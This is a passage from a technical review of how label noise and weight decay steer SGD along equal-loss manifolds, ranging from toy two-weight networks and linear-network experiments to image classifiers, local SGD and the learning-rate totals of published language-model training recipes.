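Weight decay and label noise move the weights towards balance equally fast when the decay strength γ is about ησ²/2, which is 0.00005 at η = 0.01. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the effect of decay ten times slower and the effect of noise a hundred times slower. Averaging over B independently perturbed labels lowers the γ at which the two are equal to ησ²/(2B), so large batches also favour decay. Even without noise, decay keeps moving the weights towards balance after the error has died out.

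A learning-rate schedule also reduces the effect of weight decay less than the effect of noise, because the total effect of decay depends on the sum of η and the total effect of noise depends on the sum of η². Compared with a constant rate, a linear decrease to zero halves the effect of weight decay and cuts noise-driven drift to a third.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves a general version of this result for gradient flow. As γ goes to zero, the weights follow the path they would take without decay until they reach the manifold. After a time of about 1/γ, or 1/(ηγ) steps, they move along it in the direction that shortens the weight vector fastest. The proof requires the weights to stay bounded when trained without decay, which excludes classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly.

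In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues hid half the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 and trained a factorized model to fit the rest, with γ = 0.001 and η = 0.01. Assuming time is the number of steps multiplied by η, the model fitted the visible entries after about 100 steps, but with many large singular values. All but three later decayed towards zero, and after about a million steps the model had recovered the hidden entries too.

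Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and doing well on new data. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives a decline of 2ηγ per step after memorization, the same rate as in the two-weight network, and uses it to bound the delay. It does not determine the exact constant for AdamW, the version of Adam with separate weight decay.

### When decay and noise favour different solutions

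In the two-weight network, weight decay and noise move the weights to the same place because x² + y² is both the squared length of the weights and the sharpness on the hyperbola, which is a coincidence of this model.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) trains a linear model with three weights on one example, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a label of 3. The solutions form the plane w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3. With weight decay, the model quickly reaches this plane and then moves straight to the point on it closest to the origin, (1, 1, 1). Label noise would cause no drift here because the sharpness is 3 everywhere on the plane.

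Weight decay and label noise can also favour opposite solutions. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its output for the inputs 2 and 1 is 2a² + b². If the label is 1, the solutions form the ellipse 2a² + b² = 1. Weight decay favours the shortest solution, a² = ½ and b = 0, which has a squared length of ½ and a sharpness of 8. Label noise favours the flattest, a = 0 and b² = 1, which has a squared length of 1 and a sharpness of 4. The choice affects predictions, because when both inputs are 1, the first solution outputs ½ and the second outputs 1.

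Each step multiplies a by 1 − ηγ − 4ηρ and b by 1 − ηγ − 2ηρ. Taking half the logarithm of a minus the logarithm of b cancels the direct effect of ρ, and what remains changes on average by

ηγ/2 − 2η²σ² per step

With γ = 0.0005 and σ = 0.1, the noise and weight-decay terms are equal at η = 0.0125. At η = 0.1, noise is eight times stronger than decay and the weights drift towards a = 0, while at η = 0.001, decay is about twelve times stronger and they drift towards b = 0. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 during training therefore reverses the drift, although the run may end long before the weights have moved back.

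Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived one equation for how decay and noise together change quantities such as Δ, which stay constant under gradient flow without decay. The equation applies whenever a continuous rescaling of the weights leaves the loss on every example the same. Decay shrinks these quantities towards zero, while noise can raise or lower them. They proved that, apart from special cases such as an exact fit, each rescaling direction has exactly one resting point, which attracts the weights.

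In a two-layer network, weight decay alone would make the layers equal in size, while noise alone would make their gradient noise equal. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) compares the effect of noise in such networks to that of weight decay, but in its experiments SGD balanced the gradient noise exactly and the layer sizes only approximately.

Decay also keeps the weights slightly off the manifold. At the balanced resting point of the two-weight network, xy = 1 − γ, or 0.9995 for γ = 0.0005. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proves that, for simple quadratic losses, constant decay can keep training from reaching the true minimum, and it recommends varying the decay strength during training.

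### Slopes that remain in the loss

A valley floor that looks level may still slope a little. If the loss changes by s per unit of distance along the floor, gradient descent moves the weights by ηs per step. Under label noise, the drift in the straight valley is η²ch′/4 per step, so the slope is the stronger influence whenever

s > ηch′/4

For h = 1 + u² at u = 1, with c = 1 and η = 0.01, this threshold is 0.005. A slope this size changes the loss by 0.005 per unit of distance, which is no more than the average loss from jitter at the starting point. It would be hard to see in a noisy loss curve, but it would move the weights as fast as the noise does. At η = 0.0003, the threshold falls to 0.00015.

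Large language models probably have many such slopes. Ziyin, Li and colleagues argue that exact fits are irrelevant for these models because the amount of training text far exceeds the size of the model. Li, Wen and Lyu support their manifold assumption partly with evidence that language-model training happens in something like a river valley, with many low-loss solutions along the bottom. But a river bed slopes downhill, so the weights would move along it at a speed of order η even without noise.

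Moving along a symmetry, such as the rescaling that links the points of the hyperbola, doesn't change the loss on any example, so there is no slope in that direction. But it doesn't change the network's function either. When a movement does change predictions on new inputs, even a few training examples that distinguish between the solutions can create a slope. Noise is therefore most likely to control the drift in directions that don't affect the network's output.

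### The timescale of decay in language models

Language models usually train with AdamW. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, treat the weights as a moving average of past updates with a memory of 1/(ηγ) steps, where η is the learning rate and γ is the weight decay. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical value of γ in language-model training, so at η = 0.0003 the memory is about 33,000 steps.

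In the two-weight network, AdamW's decay shrinks x − y by a fraction ηγ per step, and noise shrinks it by a fraction η²/2 if v changes slowly. At these settings, decay takes 33,000 steps and noise takes 22 million, about 670 times as long. The two rates would be equal only if γ were as low as η/2, or 0.00015.

In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models to find the best weight decay strength for each model and data set size. They expressed the decay time at the peak learning rate, 1/(ηγ), as a fraction of the run. The best fraction fell from about 1 at one training token per parameter to about 0.01 at 1,000 tokens per parameter, so well-tuned runs last between one and a hundred decay times at the peak rate, or about half as many after accounting for their linear schedule. A long run can easily complete the selection driven by weight decay even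 if the selection driven by noise has barely begun.

Tuning can also keep total weight decay from growing with the length of a run. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) sets the decay per step to ω/T, where T is the number of steps, and finds that the best ω stays the same across model sizes. Under this rule, doubling the length of a run halves the decay per step and leaves the total unchanged. Noise-driven drift would still double if the learning-rate schedule stayed the same.

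The advantage of weight decay under a falling learning rate also depends on the optimizer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) analyses AdamC, a variant of AdamW designed to keep the size of the weights stable. Under AdamC, how far the weights have moved toward their stable size depends on the accumulated squared learning rate, as noise-driven drift does.

These studies measure the loss or the size of the weights, neither of which directly measures movement along an equal-loss manifold. Many language-model layers normalize their signals, so multiplying all the weights that feed into them by the same factor doesn't change the output. The gradient is then at right angles to the weight vector, so each gradient update lengthens that vector slightly, while weight decay shortens it. The length settles where the two effects balance. This balance sets the size of each update relative to the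 weights, but it doesn't by itself determine which function the network computes.

Even this balance can take longer to reach than training lasts. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) calculates that the size of the weights under AdamW has a relaxation time of 1/(2ηγ) steps. With a weight decay γ of 0.1 and a learning rate η of about 0.000015, that is 327,680 steps, which is as long as a typical training run or longer. At the same learning rate, 1/η² is about 4.3 billion steps.

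## Experiments that trained long enough to see the drift

Training a language model for 4.3 billion steps to see where its weights settle is impractical, so experiments on noise-driven drift use small networks, higher learning rates or extra noise. In some of them, the drift clearly finishes. The most exact tests use linear networks, because researchers can calculate the favoured solution before training starts.

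### From two weights to two matrices

Arditi and colleagues extended the two-weight network to 16 inputs. Each weight becomes a 16 × 16 matrix, and the network multiplies its input first by A and then by C. The task is still to return the input unchanged. The network does this perfectly whenever C is the inverse of A, and A can be any invertible matrix. Every training step uses new examples with fresh label noise.

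Each matrix in this residual network is the identity plus a learned correction. Weight decay shrinks the corrections, so it pulls A and C towards the identity rather than zero.

To predict where the drift leads, Arditi and colleagues looked for the perfect solutions with the smallest average squared gradient. A matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. If A has the singular value s in a direction where the label noise has variance λ, that direction contributes an amount proportional to

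s² + λ/s²

The first term comes from the gradient for C and the second from the gradient for A. The sum is smallest at s = λ^(1/4). If the noise is equally strong in all directions (λ = 1), every singular value should be 1. A would then be orthogonal, meaning it can rotate or reflect its input but not stretch it. If one direction has 16 times the noise variance of another, its singular value should be twice as large.

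The equal-noise experiment used 16 seeds, each trained for 2 million steps at η = 0.02 and a batch size of 64. All the runs ended very close to an orthogonal A, but which orthogonal matrix depended on the seed. With a weight decay of γ = 0.01, A also ended close to the identity.

These runs were far longer than the drift required. The balancing rule for the two-weight network also holds for matrices. With equal noise, the difference between AAᵀ and CᵀC shrinks on average by a fraction 4η²d/B per step, where d is the number of inputs. (The factor is 4 because this loss has no ½ in front.) At these settings the drift time is 2,500 steps, so 2 million steps is 800 drift times. Once a run had reached the manifold, fewer than 20,000 steps would have cut the imbalance by a factor of 1,000.

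With unequal noise, five runs at η = 0.005 and a batch size of 16 closely followed the fourth-root rule. Adding weight decay moves each singular value closer to 1, but not all the way. For a direction with λ = 4, the predicted singular value is 1.41 without decay and about 1.26 with γ = 0.01. The measured values closely matched the predictions at several decay strengths.

Arditi and colleagues found this agreement across all nine combinations of learning rate and batch size they tried, with ten runs of each and noise variances that differed by up to a factor of 100. The relative error in AᵀA, averaged over the last quarter of training, was between 0.5 and 4.8 per cent. If A had been the identity, the error would have been 58.5 per cent. The runs kept fluctuating around the predicted solution, but less at lower learning rates and with larger batches.

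A network with three matrices also behaved as predicted in six runs of 1.5 million steps at η = 0.02. Only the first and last matrices had singular values that depended on the noise, and the middle matrix's singular values were all equal.

The favoured solution also depends on how the network represents its weights. When Arditi and colleagues replaced each correction with a product of two matrices, the network could still compute the same functions, but the corrections shrank almost to zero without any weight decay. After 800,000 steps with equal noise, their combined contribution was 0.16 per cent of the size of the input, compared with 91 per cent in the original version. A nonlinear version with ReLU units gave similar figures, 0.28 and 87 per cent. So the drift isn't limited to linear networks, although the ReLU test was just as small and also used added label noise.

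### Weak noise and a failed prediction

The fourth-root rule predicts that when one direction has very little noise, the two matrices will have very different singular values in that direction. Arditi and colleagues tested this with two inputs, lowering the noise variance λ in one direction from 0.1 to 0.0001. They used a batch size of 1 and learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, and ran each setting ten times. The singular values again settled near the predictions, which for λ = 0.0001 are 0.1 in the first matrix and 10 in the second.

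This solution is very sharp, with a largest curvature of about 200, compared with 4 when both matrices are the identity. Drift under unequal label noise can therefore lead away from the flattest solution, as Xu and colleagues found in their own model. The sharp solution would be unstable at η = 0.02, the learning rate of the main experiment.

Weak noise also makes the drift slow. Close to the predicted solution, the drift time for the quiet direction is about 1/(16η²λ) steps when λ is small. If λ is zero, the drift never finishes. The singular value in the first matrix keeps falling and the matching one in the second keeps growing, but each halving of the first takes 16 times as many steps as the one before. A single drift time for a whole network can therefore be misleading, because some directions may have settled while others have barely moved.

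One set of predictions failed, for the case where both the inputs and the label noise were stronger in one direction than in the other and the two patterns were at 45 degrees to each other. The learned matrices differed clearly from the prediction, and the gap grew as the strengths became more unequal. The errors were smaller when the two patterns lined up or were at right angles.

Arditi and colleagues tested whether large steps caused the gap by comparing learning rates of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. They trained for 400,000, 1.6 million and 6.4 million steps respectively, which kept η² × steps / B at 20, so every run had the same amount of drift. The gap remained at the lower rates, so the step size was not the cause.

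They leave the discrepancy unexplained. It may arise because they make their prediction by minimizing a fixed quantity, while drift under general noise need not follow the slope of any fixed quantity. The circling example by Damian and colleagues is an extreme case of this.

### Switching the noise on and off

The other linear experiment of 2026 tested directly whether label noise causes the movement. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* studies a network with many hidden neurons. Each neuron has a vector w of input weights and a single output weight a. For an input x and a noisy error e, one training step changes ‖w‖² − a² by exactly

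−η²e² × ((x·w)² − a²‖x‖²)

With one neuron and a single input equal to 1, this is the balancing rule of the two-weight network. The output weights start out much smaller than the input weights, so at first the bracket is usually positive and w shrinks.

The paper divides training into two phases. The network starts in the lazy regime, where it can fit its data while each neuron's input weights hardly move. Label noise makes the output weights oscillate, which gradually shrinks the input weights until the network leaves this regime. The second phase begins once all the weights are small, and the neurons then turn towards the correct function and grow to fit it.

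The first phase is the slow one. With m neurons, the network leaves the lazy regime by about

384 √(ln m) / (σ²η²√m) steps

which contains the same factor 1/(σ²η²) as the drift time of the two-weight network. For 10,000 neurons this is about 12/(σ²η²) steps, and "leaving" here means only that each neuron's input weights have moved by more than 0.01. In the second phase, fitting the function takes about ln(1/η)/η steps, according to a calculation that leaves out the noise.

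The theorem for the first phase doesn't apply to practical learning rates. It requires the learning rate η to be at most 1/C⁹⁶, where C is a large constant. Even C = 2 would limit η to about 10⁻²⁹. The evidence for the two phases at ordinary rates comes from simulations. In a run of 100,000 steps, the average length of the input weights fell first, and their alignment with the correct function rose afterwards.

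Another simulation added label noise for 5,000 steps, removed it for the next 5,000, and kept alternating. The input weights shrank only while the noise was on. The output weights oscillated near zero with noise and steadied without it. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of final solutions, because the movement started and stopped with the noise within a single run.

### Image classifiers with flipped labels

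The best-known test on a deep network dates from 2021, when Damian and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They deliberately started from poor solutions that already fitted all the training data. Ordinary minibatch SGD would stay at such an exact fit.

The experiment used two poor starting points. The first came from 2,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent and classified 76 per cent of the test pictures correctly. The second came from a network that first memorized ten copies of every training picture, each with a tenth of its pixels blanked out and a random label. The network then trained on the correct data for 1,000 epochs at η = 0.01. It fitted the correct labels too, but classified only 48 per cent of the test pictures correctly.

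From each starting point, Damian and colleagues trained for another 1,000 epochs with a batch size of 256, flipping each label with probability 0.2. They used no data augmentation or weight decay. The learning rate rose steadily for the first 300 epochs and then stayed constant. They tried several maximum rates, with three seeds for each.

The runs from the first starting point matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD from random weights, and those from the second came within 1 percentage point of it. The Hessian trace fell as test accuracy rose, and higher learning rates strengthened the effect. Momentum of 0.9 improved the results further. Damian and colleagues attribute this improvement to the tenfold increase in the regularization strength λ.

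The design separates the effect of noise from the effect of a changed target. Both starting networks had last trained with label smoothing of 0.2, so switching to random label flips added noise without changing the average loss.

Most of the drift must have come after the warm-up, because the first 300 epochs contribute only an eighth of the accumulated squared learning rate. The total for the full run is about 156,000η², where η is the maximum rate. If η were 0.1, for example, the total would be 1,560. That is 80 times the total for the second network's 1,000 epochs at η = 0.01, which left it at 48 per cent. A higher learning rate may therefore explain part of the recovery, along with the flipped labels.

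The weights may also not have drifted along a single manifold. Damian and colleagues measured accuracy and estimated the trace from the strength of the label noise in the gradients, but neither measurement shows the path the weights took. A rising learning rate can make a sharp solution unstable and push the weights out of their valley. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training with label noise finds flatter and better solutions, but weaker evidence that it finds them through the slow drift the theory describes.

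Label noise also helped in later work that did not use poor starting points. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from random weights for 160 epochs at η = 0.1, without momentum or weight decay. Flipping 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the labels at each step raised test accuracy by around 1.5 percentage points. The networks trained with noise also kept more of their accuracy when pruned to the same size as the others. The gain in test accuracy is much smaller than the recovery from 48 per cent, as one would expect when ordinary SGD starts from a reasonable place. Because the noise was present from the first step, the gain may have come from early training rather than from drift after the network had fitted its data.

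The same paper looked for shrinking weights in a wide residual network trained on 64 images. The length of the first layer's weights fell noticeably when the labels were noisy. Without noise, the loss curves stayed close to those of a linear approximation of the network, as in the lazy regime. So the first phase of the linear theory has a counterpart in a real architecture, at least on a tiny data set.

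### Stronger drift without added noise

Gu and colleagues (2023) found that local SGD can strengthen the drift from ordinary minibatch noise. In local SGD, K workers each train their own copy of the network for H steps and then average their weights. Engineers introduced it to reduce communication between machines. Ordinary parallel SGD combines the workers' gradients at every step, which is equivalent to H = 1.

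The valley model explains the stronger drift. With K workers and a total batch size of B, each worker uses a batch of B/K, so the variance of its jitter across the valley is K times larger, and so is its drift. All the workers drift in the same direction, so averaging preserves the drift. Their random movements along the valley differ, so averaging reduces them to the level of ordinary SGD.

The extra drift takes time to build up, because averaging cancels most of the jitter at the end of each round. Gu and colleagues' equation implies that, in a valley of curvature h, the drift is

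1 + (K − 1)ψ times that of SGD, with ψ = 1 − (1 − e^(−x))/x and x = 2ηHh

The fraction ψ is 5 per cent at x = 0.1, 37 per cent at x = 1 and 90 per cent at x = 10, so H must grow at least in proportion to 1/η to get much of the extra drift. Gu and colleagues also proved that the weights from local SGD and SGD stay within a distance of order √η of each other over about 1/η steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a difference in drift can appear only in longer runs.

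They compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, using a 56-layer ResNet and a batch size of 4,096, and on ImageNet, using ResNet-50 and a batch size of 8,192. The learning rate stayed constant in each comparison. Local SGD gave better test accuracy only if the learning rate was small, training was long and H suited the learning rate:

- With a small learning rate of 0.32, local SGD beat SGD even from random weights. Starting from a network that SGD had already trained only shortened the wait.
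- With a high learning rate of 3.2 at the start of training, local SGD had trouble lowering the loss and ended with worse accuracy. At 1.6 its advantage disappeared even when it started from a trained network.
- In the first few epochs local SGD was often worse than SGD, and its advantage grew as training continued.
- On CIFAR-10, with 250 epochs after the switch to local SGD, raising H helped up to a point and then hurt at learning rates of 0.5 or more. At lower rates, accuracy kept rising with H.

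At the learning rates that worked best for SGD, local SGD improved test accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (η = 0.5, H = 750) and by 0.3 points on ImageNet (η = 0.064, H = 26). Local SGD lowers the training loss more slowly, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gains, because stopping ordinary SGD early, at an even higher training loss, gives worse test results.

The CIFAR-10 run is at the edge of what the theory covers, because the workers averaged their weights only four times in about 3,050 steps (250 epochs of about 12 steps each). The ImageNet runs had about 300 rounds of averaging in the 50 epochs after the switch. Their ηH was only 1.7, so directions with a curvature near 1 received most of the extra drift, while those with a curvature of 0.01 received almost none. This may be one reason for the smaller gain on ImageNet, although the two experiments differed in many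 other ways.

Gu and colleagues call the link between stronger drift and better accuracy a hypothesis. In another test, they added workers while keeping η and H the same. According to their equation, this leaves the drift unchanged but reduces the random movement along the manifold. Accuracy improved on both data sets. This supports the hypothesis, but accuracy still doesn't measure how far the weights drifted.

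### The dispute over a short-lived benefit

Before this work, researchers disagreed about when to switch from SGD to local SGD. Lin and colleagues (2020) recommended switching right after the first learning rate cut. This worked well on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the gain was sometimes only 0.1 percentage points. Ortiz and colleagues (2021) ran a larger set of ImageNet experiments and found that switching after the first cut could reduce accuracy, while switching after a later cut improved it. They suggested that the benefit of local SGD lasts only a short time, so it is best to switch as late as possible. They attributed the different result on CIFAR-10 to the task's smaller size.

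Gu and colleagues explain the disagreement as a conflict between needing a low learning rate and needing many steps after the switch. Early in a run the learning rate may still be too high, but waiting for it to fall leaves fewer steps. The best time to switch therefore depends on the schedule and the data set.

Gu and colleagues also point out that in the experiments by Ortiz and colleagues, the benefit usually vanished right after the next learning rate cut, not after a fixed amount of training. Ortiz and colleagues kept H constant, so each cut in η also reduced ηH and, with it, the extra drift. When Gu and colleagues reproduced the effect and increased H after the cut, the benefit remained.

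This result is good evidence against a fixed time limit on the benefit. But the drift theory doesn't fully explain why local SGD would lose a lead it already had. A lower learning rate slows the drift but doesn't reverse it, so weights that have reached a better part of the manifold should stay there. Some of the lead may have had another cause. Measuring where the weights are before and after the learning rate cut would help settle this, but the dispute has been about test accuracy.

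### How long these runs really were

Training for many epochs does not guarantee much drift. For comparison, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the ResNet and trained it on CIFAR-10 for 64,000 steps with a batch size of 128 and momentum of 0.9. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after 32,000 steps and again after 48,000. The squared learning rate, summed over all steps, is 322, or about 32,000 using the effective learning rate, which momentum makes ten times higher.

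The table uses effective rates. The last column divides by the batch size because a larger batch weakens the noise. The entries for the runs by Damian and colleagues use an assumed maximum rate of 0.1, and the entry for the 160-epoch ResNet-18 run uses an assumed batch size of 128.

| Run | Steps | Sum of η² | Sum of η² / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet recipe of 2015, CIFAR-10 | 64,000 | 32,000 | 250 |
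| Damian and colleagues, no momentum | 195,000 | 1,560 | 6 |
| Damian and colleagues, momentum 0.9 | 195,000 | 156,000 | 610 |
| ResNet-18 with flipped labels, 160 epochs | 62,500 | 625 | 5 |
| Gu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 after the switch | 3,050 | 760 | 0.2 |
| Gu and colleagues, ImageNet after the switch | 7,800 | 32 | 0.004 |
| Arditi and colleagues, 16 inputs | 2 million | 800 | 12.5 |

Measured by accumulated squared learning rate, several of the experiments were shorter than the ordinary recipe. A run by Damian and colleagues at a rate of 0.1 would have three times as many steps as the 2015 recipe, but only 5 per cent of its accumulated squared learning rate without momentum, or five times the recipe's total with momentum. The last column leaves out local SGD's extra drift, which can multiply the figure by up to the number of workers. With 32 workers, the CIFAR-10 figure could rise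 from 0.2 to 6.

The rows are only roughly comparable because the networks differ in curvature and noise strength. We can convert the total into drift times only for the linear network, where a total of 12.5 was enough for 800 drift times. Nobody has measured the constant needed for this conversion in the image classifiers, so a total of 250 could be many drift times or a small fraction of one.

A high accumulated squared learning rate also has no effect without noise. The full-batch run that gave Damian and colleagues their 76 per cent solution reached an effective learning rate of 10. In only 2,000 steps, it accumulated a total of about 72,000, more than twice that of the 2015 recipe, but its gradients contained no sampling noise and the solution was poor. The total for the ordinary recipe may overstate its drift, because minibatch noise can fade.

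The linear experiments therefore confirm the direction of the drift and its dependence on lasting noise, with one clear exception when the inputs and the noise have different patterns. The evidence from image classifiers is less direct, because the studies favored drift in two ways that ordinary runs don't. Two of the studies added label noise, and the third strengthened the effect of minibatch noise by letting workers train separately. The main tests also held the learning rate constant, at least after a warm-up.

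## Step counts of real training runs compared with the drift time

The training settings of open models are public, so we can calculate the sum of the squared learning rates over the steps of an ordinary run. We can't tell from the settings alone whether this sum is large enough for the drift to finish, because that also depends on the noise and the shape of the loss.

### Recipes and their totals

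The 2015 ResNet recipe, a standard way to train a small image classifier, uses SGD with momentum and a weight decay of 0.0001. Newer classifiers often use AdamW. For example, in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) trained ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet for ten epochs with a weight decay of 0.005.

In pretraining, one of several training stages, a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, and it usually sees most of the text only once. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a model with a billion weights that was pretrained for 95,368 steps. The 7-billion-weight model in *Olmo 3* (2025) trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, and the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) trained on 45 trillion. The number of steps is the number of tokens divided by the batch size.

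Fine-tuning then trains the model on example conversations, often for two epochs. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeats the later stages of OLMo 2 1B, another open model with a billion weights, and gives exact update counts. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers comes last and has two stages of 2,604 steps each. In each step, the model writes 16 responses to each of 48 prompts, a program scores them, and the optimizer makes two updates.

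| Run | Batch | Peak rate and schedule | Steps | 1/η² at the peak, in steps | Sum of η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet recipe, CIFAR-10 | 128 pictures | 1 (effective), two tenfold cuts | 64,000 | 1 | 32,000 |
| ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet | 2,048 pictures | 0.0001, cosine | 6,300 | 100 million | 0.00002 |
| Pretraining, 1 billion weights | 2.1 million tokens | 0.0004, constant | 95,368 | 6 million | 0.015 |
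| Pretraining, Olmo 3 7B | 4.2 million tokens | 0.0003, modified cosine | 1.4 million | 11 million | about 0.05 |
| Pretraining, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100.6 million tokens | 0.00026, constant, then cosine | 447,000 | 15 million | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuning, OLMo 2 1B | 128 sequences | 0.00003, linear | 13,466 | 1.1 billion | 0.000004 |
| Reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B, one stage | 384 responses | 0.0000005, constant | 5,208 | 4 trillion | 0.0000000013 |

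The Olmo 3 figure is based on the assumption that the learning rate follows an ordinary cosine decay to a tenth of its peak. Even a constant learning rate at the peak would give only 0.13.

Other recent recipes give similar totals. The two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) would reach about 0.03 and 0.014 if they kept their peak rate and largest batch throughout. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) fine-tunes for 30,382 steps at a peak rate of 0.00003, for a total of 0.000009. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), fine-tuning on a much larger set of 47.6 billion tokens gives at most 0.00006. The reinforcement learning in *WildTrace* (2026) lasts 450 steps at a rate of 0.000001, for a total of about 0.000000002 if each of the four minibatches per step produces an update.

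Totals are easiest to compare between stages that use the same model design and type of optimizer. For the designs with a billion weights, fine-tuning adds nearly 4,000 times less than pretraining, and a stage of reinforcement learning adds about 12 million times less. The gradient can still change the model a good deal in these stages. Adam moves each weight by roughly η per step, so over the fine-tuning run a weight could move by about 0.2 if all the steps pointed the same way, but would typically move by only 0.002, the square root of the summed η², if they pointed in random directions. Noise in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can therefore do little to continue a slow selection, unless it is far more effective than the noise in pretraining.

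In reinforcement learning, some of the noise can also fade. The method scores each response relative to the others for the same prompt, so when all 16 responses receive the same score, the prompt contributes no reward gradient and therefore no noise from that gradient.

Weight decay has a much larger effect on the pretraining runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses the Muon optimizer for most of its weight matrices and AdamW for some other weights, both with a decay strength of 0.1. Its learning rates add up to about 90 over all steps, so the run lasts about nine decay times. The billion-weight pretraining run uses AdamW with a decay strength of 0.033 and lasts just over one decay time.

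### Rescaling the weights changes 1/η²

The totals for the table's two image classifiers differ by a factor of more than a billion, even though the models do similar jobs. The ResNet run has only ten times as many steps as the other. Nearly all the rest of the difference comes from the learning rate, which means something different under SGD and AdamW.

SGD multiplies the gradient by η to get the change in weight. The gradient has units of loss divided by weight, so η has units of weight squared divided by loss. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so its η has the same units as a weight. With either optimizer, changing the units of weight changes 1/η² but not the number of steps the drift takes.

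For example, take the two-weight network and store each weight as a number ten times larger, so that X = 10x and Y = 10y. The network now multiplies its input by XY/100, which leaves its output unchanged. The gradient for X is a tenth of the gradient for x, but X has to move ten times as far. SGD therefore needs a learning rate 100 times higher to produce exactly the same sequence of outputs. With label noise of σ = 0.1:

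| | Original weights | Weights stored ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1/η² | 10,000 steps | 1 step |
| Curvature at the balanced solution | 2 | 0.02 |
| h″, how fast the curvature rises on either side | 4 | 0.0004 |
| Drift time, 4/(η²ch″) | 1 million steps | 1 million steps |

A run of 100,000 steps is ten times as long as 1/η² on the first scale and 100,000 times as long on the second. On both scales the run lasts a tenth of the drift time, because the changes in η² and h″ cancel. An estimate of the drift time therefore has to include the curvature. Under Adam, the same rescaling requires a learning rate ten times higher, which makes 1/η² 100 times smaller.

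We can do the same for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by measuring each step relative to the size of the weights. In layers where weight decay and the updates keep that size steady, the relative step is about √(2ηγ) if successive updates point in unrelated directions. With η = 0.00026 and γ = 0.1, this is about 0.7 per cent. Substituting it for η reduces 1/η² from 15 million steps to about 19,000. The run then looks 23 times as long as 1/η², instead of 3 per cent as long, and its accumulated total is about 18 instead of 0.022. Neither total is a number of drift times, because neither includes how fast the sharpness changes along the manifold.

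### What noise and curvature measurements can add

For next-token prediction, the strength of the noise can be derived from theory. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that when a model's predicted probabilities are exactly right, the covariance of the gradient noise from one example equals the Hessian of the loss. In the simplest case, a model predicts a coin toss, computing the probability p of heads from a single adjustable score, the log-odds. The gradient with respect to the score is p minus the outcome, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If p is correct, the variance of this gradient is p(1 − p), which is also the curvature of the loss.

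Minibatch noise in a language model therefore acts like fresh label noise with c = 1/B, where B is the number of independent examples in a batch. Liu and colleagues applied Li, Wang and Arora's theorem and found that each step of SGD drifts by η²/(4B) times the slope of the Hessian trace.

*Olmo 3* lists a "peak training temperature" for every stage, which is η²/B at the peak learning rate, with B in tokens. It is about 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ in pretraining and almost the same at the start of the next stage, which halves the batch size and lowers the peak learning rate by a factor of about √2. Under SGD, equal values would mean equally fast drift if the slope of the trace stayed the same. The drift speeds might still differ under AdamW, because it divides updates by the recent size of the gradients, which can cancel much of the effect of the noise strength.

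Liu and colleagues also measured curvature in transformers with 235 million weights, trained on artificial text. Ordinary training gave a Hessian trace of about 8. A second method, designed to make the model less useful for later tasks, reached the same loss of 3.20 with a trace of about 19. A small classifier that used the models' internal features was right 55.7 per cent of the time with the first model and 50.2 per cent with the second. So models with equal loss can differ in sharpness and in how useful their features are for later tasks.

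These measurements don't provide a drift time, because they give the trace at separate points but not how fast it changes with distance. Recording the distance between checkpoints would allow a rough estimate of that slope. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is more widely useful, since it helps in choosing a stable learning rate, but it doesn't provide a drift time either, because noise causes no drift in a valley of constant width, however steep.

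### Pretraining on a loss that keeps falling

The theorem Liu and colleagues use starts from a model that already predicts every probability correctly. They judged that training a model to that point on real large-scale text would take too much computation, so they generated text from sources with known probabilities. One source was a small language model restricted to 2,000 tokens, for which the lowest possible loss is 1.865. Ordinary pretraining usually stops while the loss is still falling, so the weights may never reach an equal-loss manifold.

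Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, describe the pretraining loss as a river valley. The valley has steep walls, and the river at the bottom slopes gently downhill. At every point on the river, the gradient points along the direction in which the loss curves least. They proved that, under this assumption, SGD moves along the river by an amount proportional to the sum of η, while noise keeps it above the river and adds about

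(d − 1)ησ²/2

to the loss. Here d is the number of weights and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in each direction across the valley. A high learning rate moves the weights faster downstream but keeps the loss high, and a final decay then lets them settle near the river.

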